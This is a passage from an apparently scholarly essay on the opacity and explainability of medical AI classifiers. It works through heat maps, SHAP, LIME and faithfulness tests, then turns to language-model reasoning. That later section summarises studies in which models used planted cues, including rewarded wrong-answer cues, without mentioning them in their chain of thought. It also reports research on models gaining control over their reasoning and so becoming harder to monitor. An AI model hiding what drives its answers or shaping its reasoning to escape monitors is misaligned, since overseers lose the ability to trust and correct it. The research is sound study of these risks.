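| No ruler, smaller lesion | 48 | harmless | harmless | harmless |

With the rulers in place, the surrogate and the classifier agree on 47 + 48 = 95 of the 100 photographs. When the rulers are removed, they agree on only 3 + 48 = 51. The surrogate's rule is easy to read, makes medical sense and correctly predicts the classifier's output 95% of the time with the rulers in place, but the classifier never uses lesion size.

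Suppose also that 50 of the lesions are melanomas, 45 of them photographed with a ruler and 5 without. The classifier then labels 90 of the original photographs correctly. Without the rulers, it labels every lesion harmless and misses all 50 melanomas. A doctor who had seen the surrogate's rule and both good results would have had no warning that the classifier would fail on snapshots from a patient's phone.

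Testing more photographs would not have helped much. If a surrogate agreed with its classifier on all of 100 randomly chosen photographs, a statistician could be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 3% of photographs chosen in the same way. That limit doesn't apply to photographs taken in a different way. Fidelity also measures only how well the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a particular set of inputs, while the doctor wants to know what produced the classifier's outputs.

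An intervention would have shown quite easily that the surrogate was wrong, even if the tester had never thought about rulers. The surrogate's rule implies that enlarging a small lesion to 8 mm should change the output to "melanoma". If she edited a few photographs to test this, the classifier's output would stay the same. Discovering what the classifier does respond to would be harder, because someone has to think of the ruler first. A heat map highlighting the ruler might give her the idea, and she would not have to trust the map, since she could remove the ruler and see whether the output changed.

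Oh and Jin discuss a study by DeGrave and colleagues that found a real fault of this kind in networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that show which side of the patient is which. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size, so the networks were using the markers. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, which labelled their images differently. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

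The heat maps in that study seem to have been right about the markers, and the swap gave the researchers good reason to believe them without a method to explain the heat maps themselves. The researchers still needed to know something about X-rays, because a heat map highlights a marker and a diseased lung in the same colours. Only someone who knows where the images came from and what radiologists look for can tell that relying on the marker is a fault.

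Oh and Jin go on to describe a hypothetical case that ordinary testing could not resolve. In every hospital that anyone can test, sick patients always lie on the X-ray table in one position and healthy patients in another. One network has learned to recognise the disease and another has learned to recognise the position. They give identical answers on every available image, so more data cannot distinguish them. A single sick patient lying like a healthy one would, but by assumption no such patient turns up. To tell the networks apart, someone has to add signs of disease to an image without altering the position, or find a ward that places everyone in the same way.

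The same reasoning applies to a surrogate and its classifier. If every large lesion had a ruler beside it and no small lesion did, the surrogate and classifier would agree on all 100 photographs. But the link between P and A is easier to test than the link between A and the disease, because the investigator can run A on any picture as often as she likes, while she can't find a patient with a particular disease and posture on demand.

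Interventions also have limits. An edited photograph may be unlike anything in A's training data, and A might react to the smudge where the ruler used to be. This is why DeGrave and colleagues compared the markers with random patches. There are also far more possible changes than anyone could try, and features can matter in combination when none matters alone. Such tests can therefore show that A responds to the ruler, but not that it responds to nothing else important.

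### Does the regress prove too much?

Suppose the doctor relies on a published test of the network instead of explanations. Somebody chose the photographs, a pathologist diagnosed each lesion under a microscope, and a computer calculated the percentages. The doctor has inspected none of this. If she may not believe P until someone has made P transparent, it is hard to see why she may believe the pathologist, whose brain nobody can survey either.

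Ancient sceptics made a similar argument, that anyone who gives a reason must keep giving further reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something unsupported. If this shows that nobody can have good reason to believe an explanation method, it shows the same about test results, experts and most other things.

In practice, people manage without an endless chain of reasons. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, mention that doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. The philosopher Koskinen denies that explanation methods can provide publicly acceptable reasons for an opaque system's conclusions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that some uncertainty is inevitable even in entirely human science, because induction can always go wrong. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*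 (2025) borrows Wittgenstein's idea that a tool for acquiring knowledge needs no justification as long as its use is justified. That argument was made in defence of opaque AI, but it applies equally well to an opaque explanation method.

Durán himself gives a good example of a justified tool. People have reason to believe what they see through a microscope because its makers built and calibrated it according to the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and a scientific community can accept or reject what they report. They don't have to examine the microscope with another microscope. He offers this as a model for how belief in algorithms can be justified, and belief in an explanation method could be justified in the same way. For example, an engineer could train a network to respond to rulers, apply P to it, and see whether P identifies the ruler. If P identifies many planted faults of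 many kinds, she has some reason to believe its results for a network whose faults she doesn't know.

Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* (2021) nevertheless says that computational reliabilism, their view that belief in an output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, does not inherit the regress. One defense is that reliabilists generally hold that a reliable process justifies a belief even if the believer cannot prove the process reliable. People were right to believe their eyes long before anyone had a theory of vision. On this view, the doctor's belief in a test result needs no infinite series of further tests. But then her belief about how A works needs no infinite series of explanations either, provided that P is reliable about A.

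The other defence concerns how pieces of evidence fit together. Durán and Pozzi stress that a reliabilist's evidence comes from independent sources, so that a validation test, for example, does not depend on the outcome of scientific debate. Each additional independent check strengthens the evidence, unlike a chain of explanations, which gets weaker with every link. If three independent checks would each miss a certain fault one time in five, all three would miss it only once in 125 times.

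This is a real advantage, but explanation methods can have it too. A fidelity test, an intervention and a planted fault each check P separately, rather than adding links to a chain. In either use, the checks must actually be independent. The 90% accuracy and 95% fidelity in the ruler example were not independent, because both came from the same 100 photographs, and the rulers made both unreliable.

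Reliabilism still has the advantage that testing A's accuracy gives direct evidence of whether the next diagnosis is likely to be right. Checking P gives evidence of whether P describes A, but someone must then judge whether A's way of working is a good one. A doctor who only wants to know how often the network is right therefore has less to establish if she tests its accuracy directly.

### The exchange of 2021

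In a commentary in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* as Durán and Jongsma's article, Véliz and colleagues noted that the article seems to contradict itself. In the abstract, Durán and Jongsma describe computational reliabilism as a view "which does not require transparency", but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that black-box algorithms are reliable and their results trustworthy.

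If transparency were necessary, the regress would undermine Durán and Jongsma's own position. They hold that explanation methods cannot justify the belief that A is transparent. If nobody could establish A's reliability without that belief, nobody could establish the reliability of any black box, and their article's main conclusion would be false.

Perhaps they wrote "necessary" when they meant "useful". Just before that passage, they recommend transparency as an additional reliability indicator, their term for a test, practice or kind of expertise that gives reason to think an algorithm is reliable. They leave open how transparency and the other indicators would work together. This reading makes the article consistent with its abstract, but it weakens the regress, because an explanation can contribute to the case for A's reliability only if someone has a genuine reason to believe it.

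Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, sympathises with the reliabilist approach but thinks Durán and Jongsma underestimate transparency because they conflate different types of opacity. One type is Burrell's mismatch between machine optimisation and human reasoning. If Durán and Jongsma mean this type, Mishra finds it unclear why transparency methods would not be enough to overcome it.

The objection seems fair. A decision tree about asymmetry and width is on a human scale, so if it were true of A, it would reduce the mismatch that Burrell describes. It would not reduce opacity in the sense used by Humphreys or by Durán and Formanek, since still no one could survey the five billion operations. Durán and Jongsma first define opacity as the impossibility of surveying an algorithm, but later say that Burrell's type is the one that concerns them. The first definition makes it easy to show that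 transparency cannot overcome opacity altogether. But transparency may still give reason for trust, because a person can have good reason to believe things about a process she can't survey, as computational reliabilism itself requires.

Some commentators resisted the idea that transparency shifts the question of opacity from the black box to the explaining program, but *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a later article, accepts it. The article still treats what it calls semantic transparency as fundamental to explaining AI in medicine.

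In their reply to the commentaries, Durán and Jongsma attribute some of the doubts about reliabilism to a habit of thinking in terms of transparency. They present their view as a genuine alternative to transparency, in which people can add further indicators and rank them. They agree with the commentator Grote that a measure of the uncertainty in a program's outputs could be one of these indicators. They don't address their article's claim that transparency is necessary. The open-ended list fits best with the reading that transparency is one useful indicator, as does Durán and Pozzi's later remark that nobody should abandon the pursuit of transparency.

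Véliz and colleagues also had a worry that reliability does not address. If an opaque program recommends a course of chemotherapy, the recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and the patient and her doctor cannot find out what that judgement was. Durán and Jongsma had anticipated a version of this worry. They blame the lack of choice, not the opacity, and would have the program rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the patient can apply her own values. That would help, but a ranking also depends on some weighing of pain against survival. An explanation might reveal that weighing, but it would need checking like any other explanation.

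### What remains of the argument

The regress is a good argument against offering an explanation as proof. Suppose the doctor sees a heat map over the ear, with the lesion's border highlighted, but knows nothing about how well such maps reflect how the network reached its diagnosis. The map gives her no more reason to believe the diagnosis. A second program that explained the map would not help if she knew just as little about that program.

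Her position is different if researchers have altered the borders of several hundred lesions and found that the output changed as expected from the map, while altering random patches of the same size made little difference. The highlighted border is then evidence of what the network responded to. She can combine it with her knowledge that melanomas often have irregular borders and with the network's record on biopsied lesions. The evidence would be limited to photographs like those in the experiment, and the network would still be opaque, because nobody would have followed its operations from the pixels to the diagnosis.

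## Do heat maps and simplified models show what a classifier computes?

LIME, SHAP and gradient heat maps are among the best-known methods for explaining classifiers. Each gives every part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to one output. Even on a classifier small enough to check by hand, the three can give quite different scores when all the arithmetic is correct.

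### Three methods on one small classifier

Suppose a classifier responds to three features of a photograph: an irregular border, uneven colour and a ruler. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the melanoma score is

0.1 + 0.4 × ruler + 0.4 × border × colour.

Border and colour therefore count only when both are present. A photograph with all three features scores 0.9, and one with none scores 0.1.

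LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out random patches of a photograph, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model, which adds up one number for each patch still visible, to match the classifier's outputs. The fit minimizes the squared differences between the two models' outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the resulting numbers are the explanation.

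The small classifier allows only eight copies. If LIME uses just the original and the three copies that each lack one feature, each removal lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, so each feature gets 0.4. If LIME weights all eight copies equally, the ruler still gets 0.4, but border and colour get 0.2 each, because removing one of them changes nothing when the other is already missing. The ruler can therefore tie with the border or count twice as much, depending on how fast the weights fall with distance from the original, a setting that few readers of the explanation would see.

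SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a background case, adds the features of the real case one at a time, and records how much the score changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for feature j out of d features:

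Φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that excludes j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The term v(J, x) is the classifier's average output when the features in J keep their values from x and the rest take values from the background cases.

Let the background be a photograph with none of the three features. For the border, the formula gives weight 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to {colour}, 1/6 to {ruler} and 1/3 to {colour, ruler}. Adding the border raises the score by 0.4 if colour is already there and doesn't change it otherwise, so the border's value is 0.4/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.2. Colour's value is also 0.2, and the ruler's is 0.4. The values add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

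A gradient heat map instead uses calculus to work out how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The procedure that trains neural networks can calculate all these slopes in one pass, and the map colours the pixels where the slope is steepest. The same method works on the small classifier if each feature can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For the photograph with all three features, every slope is 0.4.

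Slopes describe only tiny changes. If a score has levelled off near its maximum, they can be close to zero even for the features that raised it. Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, therefore averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, to the real image x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xⱼ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Here S is the class score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the small classifier, the border's slope at α is 0.4α, which averages 0.2.

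| Method | Border | Colour | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, at most one feature removed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME, all eight copies equally weighted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| SHAP, background photograph without a ruler | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| SHAP, background photograph with a ruler | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every row is a correct calculation about the same classifier. In the fourth row, SHAP assigns the ruler zero because the background photograph also has a ruler, so the ruler contributes nothing to the difference between the two photographs' scores. But removing the ruler from the patient's photograph would lower its score from 0.9 to 0.5, so a doctor would be wrong to read the zero as "the ruler doesn't matter".

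The same thing happens with real images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) points out that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark pixels no credit, however important they are, because they match the baseline. The method can therefore overlook a melanoma, which is often the darkest part of the image.

### Randomizing the network

In the early years, researchers often judged heat maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this was unreliable. They used Inception v3, the design that Lynch later trained on images of skin. Their version had been trained on everyday photographs, and they replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a heat map describes what the network learned, it should change a great deal once those weights are gone.

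Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses the slopes at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map of a bird whether the network was trained or random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was soon unrelated to the original.

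In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned a general relationship between the digit's shape and its label. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any information about a network.

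These tests can expose a bad method, but later work showed they are a poor way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and the label depended on only one of them, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get nearly perfect scores on these checks, since two random maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because those layers can't respond to anything the lower layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients. But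 Guided Backprop's map also hardly changed when every layer was random, and their argument about the lower layers doesn't cover that case.

### When methods disagree

Different methods may explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. When comparing explanations, they mostly ignored the exact scores and looked at which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

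Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared in the same position on both lists. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large segments of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings of individual pixels by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

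Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient and Integrated Gradients rows in the table above differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the photograph, while Integrated Gradients compares the photograph with a blank one. Rankings of single pixels are also bound to be noisy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. But users seldom know what a given method measures.

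Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for one network's predictions about defendants, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate.

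Choosing between heat maps by intuition is particularly risky. A dermatologist who saw one map highlighting the lesion's border and another highlighting the ruler in the photograph would naturally prefer the first. If the network had learned to recognise rulers, she would have rejected the map that showed this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. That may help if the models also become simpler, but the methods can agree and still all be wrong about what a model computes.

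Explanations can also conflict when the method stays the same but the model changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes simulated data in which two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome. SHAP's ranking of the two reversed about half the time, as one would expect if chance determined which feature each equally accurate model relied on more. Each ranking might be true of its own model, but a scientist who read it as a discovery about the disease would be reporting a chance result. When one feature had a much larger effect, the ranking was stable.

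### The impossibility theorem

People usually want to learn from an attribution what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant who reads that her income counted against her expects a higher income to help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee that such inferences are correct. If the model could be any of a fairly rich set, a user who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether the output would rise or fall.

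Suppose a model scores lesions by width alone, and the background consists of two lesions, one 2 mm wide with a score of 0.1 and one 10 mm wide with a score of 0.5. The patient's lesion is 6 mm wide and also scores 0.5. The background average is 0.3, so SHAP gives width an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At 7 mm, the score might rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4 before returning to 0.5 at 10 mm. The attribution is 0.2 either way, so it doesn't tell the doctor whether the score would rise or fall if the lesion grew by a millimetre.

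The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on the background. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

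Formally, let F be the set of models that the user considers possible, x the case, j the feature, and δ the largest change in the feature that interests her. Let g⁰ and g¹ be two ways in which the output might vary over that range, such as rising and falling. The user follows some rule h, which takes the attributions and returns the probability that she answers "g¹". The rule's specificity, Spec(h), is her lowest probability of correctly rejecting g¹ over all models in F that follow g⁰. Its sensitivity, Sens(h), is her lowest probability of correctly answering g¹ over all models in F that follow g¹. For every complete and linear method and every rule h,

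Spec(h) ≤ 1 − Sens(h).

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that never misses a falling score will always be wrong about some model whose score is rising.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the range of interest, and the background includes some of them. Second, F contains models that follow g⁰ or g¹ within the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such models. As in the lesion width example, the proof works by changing the model outside the range to give the attribution any desired value, while leaving the model's behaviour near the case unchanged.

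The theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open whether attributions usually work, because specificity and sensitivity are defined by the worst model in F. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets and varying one feature at a time, by up to a tenth of its range, to see how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

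The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because people ask about features such as income and age. The image experiments tested single pixels, and hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports scoring groups of features instead of single features. It proves that single-feature scores fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas group scores can succeed. In the small classifier above, "border and colour together add 0.4" is exactly right, but any division of the 0.4 between them hides the fact that neither adds anything alone.

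Günther and colleagues extended the negative results on tabular data to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the model's output alone would allow. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, as is SHAP if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Both methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its tree has a limited depth or that its slopes cannot change too quickly.

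This standard is demanding because an explanation must exclude something with certainty, and doctors seldom have that certainty in their other decisions. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. But their result shows that an attribution needs to come with a fact about the model, such as how quickly its output can change, before anyone can safely apply it to the next patient.

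### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers need a way to measure faithfulness to show that a newer method is better. The most common is the deletion test, in which they remove pixels one group at a time, starting with those ranked highest on the heat map, and record how fast the class score falls. The insertion test does the reverse, adding the highest-ranked pixels first to an empty or blurred image.

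On the small classifier, deleting the ruler first, then the border, then the colour gives scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.23. Deleting the border first, then the colour, then the ruler gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.37. A lower average is better, so a map that puts the ruler first does better on this test.

A pixel can't be removed from a photograph, so the tester must replace it with something, such as black, a blur or random noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods and 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of methods changed with the replacement used. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, whose workings anyone can read. Using zeros makes Integrated Gradients one of the best possible methods, while adding random noise makes plain gradients the best.

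The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training images. A method could therefore score well by describing how the network reacts to mostly grey images with a few patches of lesion. Other tests don't resolve this, because a review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), found that measures of faithfulness usually rank methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness.

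Developers can also optimize maps for the test itself. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to draw maps that score as well as possible on insertion. Their maps also did well on some other measures, but they say that how to verify such maps remains an open question. A map that does well on insertion does show which pixels restore the classifier's score fastest when the rest are blurred, but that may not be what a doctor wants to know.

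Some apparent progress has had a simpler cause than its inventors thought. Several recent methods use image generators to replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one through more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger examined the components of these methods separately and found that the curves didn't help. Averaging over straight paths from several images of random noise ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. It also largely avoids the problem of dark pixels. This seems to be a real improvement, though several of the nine measures have the weaknesses that Picard and colleagues describe.

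*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) suggests looking at the network's internal activity as well as its output. The network may give an altered photograph the same score but reach that score in a different way, which a test of outputs alone would miss.

The most convincing tests use networks for which the right answer is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that ordinary photographs are unsuitable because a bird classifier might rely on the branch behind the bird, so an outline of the bird is not necessarily the correct map. The paper instead uses images of circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded backgrounds unrelated to the label, so a network that classifies them well must be using the shapes.

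Other experimenters deliberately train a fault into a network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on images with a marker in a five-by-five-pixel corner region. On marked test images, the brightest point fell inside that region 96% of the time for gradient maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. It rarely did so for a network that had never trained on the marker. On clean images, the faulty network's maps still pointed to the empty corner 56% of the time for gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. This is arguably correct, because the network can also use the marker's absence as information, but it would puzzle anyone who didn't already know about the marker.

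Pooling many heat maps can reveal a fault while its effect on accuracy is still small. In an experiment with images of horses and zebras, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that a planted watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 image segments when accuracy had changed by only 3.6%.

Gradient methods do well in these tests but badly in Bilodeau's experiments, probably because the tasks differ. Finding a conspicuous object that strongly affects the output is much easier than predicting the effect of one pixel. Planted faults are also easier to find than many natural ones, because they have a location. If a network responded to the overall lighting of a photograph, a heat map would have no particular region to highlight. Günther and colleagues note that people can also deliberately mislead explanation methods.

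### Questions with reliable answers

The impossibility theorem doesn't prevent anyone from running the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a well-defined question, repeated runs are guaranteed to work where attributions are not. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. If she tries n random values, she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real effect with a probability of at least

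1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features that might act together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can do that many for one photograph, but can't repeat them for every group of ten pixels. The tester also has to know L, which she often won't for a large network.

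Attributions are still useful for choosing which groups to try, and a gradient heat map takes only one pass through the network. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to one feature, and nearly all the methods are reliable for a linear model.

Another narrow question is which parts of an image are enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. The method in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) lets the user choose how reliably the selected region must preserve that prediction, whatever the rest of the image contains. It then calibrates the region's size on other images, without needing the correct explanation for any of them.

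Which feature mattered most depends on what the image is compared with, since the ruler in the small classifier scored 0.4 against one background and 0 against another. But there is a definite answer to whether the network would still have returned "melanoma" without the ruler, and we can find it by editing the ruler out of the photograph and running the network once more.

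## Do written reasoning and internal inspection make language models less opaque?

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Besides heat maps, there are two sources of insight into them. First, most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and anyone who can see this "chain of thought" can read it. Second, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network and try to identify the computations that produce the output. They compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

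In the ear example, two language models labelled a melanoma "seborrhoeic keratosis". Suppose one of them had first written a paragraph about the lesion's waxy surface and sharp edge. A dermatologist could assess this paragraph more easily than a heat map, because she can look at the ear and see whether the edge is sharp. But the paragraph might describe the ear accurately without reporting how the model reached its diagnosis, which may have depended on something else in the request.

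### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a cue pointing to one of the options, such as "the referring doctor thinks this is a harmless wart". If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the change, and the researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue as a reason.

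Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some changes are due to chance. Suppose a model picks option A on 1,000 questions. When given a cue for C, it switches to C on 220 of them, to B on 20 and to D on 20. Chance alone would presumably produce about as many switches to C as to B or to D, so the cue accounts for about 200 of the 220. If the chain of thought mentions the cue's influence in 50 cases, the faithfulness score is 50/200, or 25%.

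Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The cues included innocent ones, such as a user's suggestion, and improper ones, such as a message offering an answer obtained without authorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the cues it used, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

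Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where a planted cue pointed to a wrong answer and the training rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the cue on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings its written reasoning mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Someone who read a hundred examples of that reasoning to find out what the model had learned would probably have seen the cue mentioned once or twice at most.

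In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence on its answers 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. They also found some evidence that reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) make the model's explanations less faithful. No single percentage describes how faithful a model is, because the result depends on the task and the cue as well as the model.

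Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes ways of detecting it from contradictory answers. For example, an experimenter can ask whether river X is longer than river Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is longer than X. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument was probably not the reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests, though not perfectly.

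Experimenters can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same diagnosis after someone changes "sharp edge" to "ragged edge" in its reasoning, the sentence about the edge probably had little influence.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

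Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought can leave out a cue and still be very informative. A model can use a simple cue, such as a referring doctor's opinion, without writing anything down. But when using a cue takes substantial reasoning, the model has to do that reasoning in the text, where people can see it.

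A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has too many successive steps to fit in those layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation rather than a commentary on it. Similarly, most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper for long division.

For this reason, many researchers now care less about whether the text mentions every influence than about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what the model is doing or about to do. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues found that the texts omitting a cue were longer than those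 mentioning it. The two results are compatible because a long text can leave out one influence and still contain plenty of evidence about what the model will do.

All this is reassuring only as long as models need to write out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can solve without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like when told to. Models could solve more without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text, and some changes in design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase models' control over their reasoning, as could training on text that other models had written. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but they expect more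 intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

In March 2026, OpenAI was more optimistic. Its researchers found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that they got worse at it with further training after the initial stage. The November study weakens that reassurance because it identifies kinds of training that improve this control.

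Developers initially train these models to predict text, and they measure how well a model does this by its perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. If this continues, ordinary progress will make the chain of thought less necessary, and therefore less informative, even if nobody wants that.

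The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, sees a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Training might also counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "refer" or "discharge". Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the output if it always shows which word will follow, and none if it fits both equally well. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

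That would be useful to someone watching for dangerous outputs. But the reward is for reasoning that predicts the output, and a text can predict an output without describing what produced it, as the surrogate's rule about width did in the ruler example.

### Features and attribution graphs

Looking inside the network avoids relying on the model's own text, but the numbers inside are hard to interpret. In one well-known image network, a single neuron (one of the network's computing units) responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

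A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. Let x be the list of activations in one layer, that is, the numbers its neurons output for one token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the few that are not. It learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

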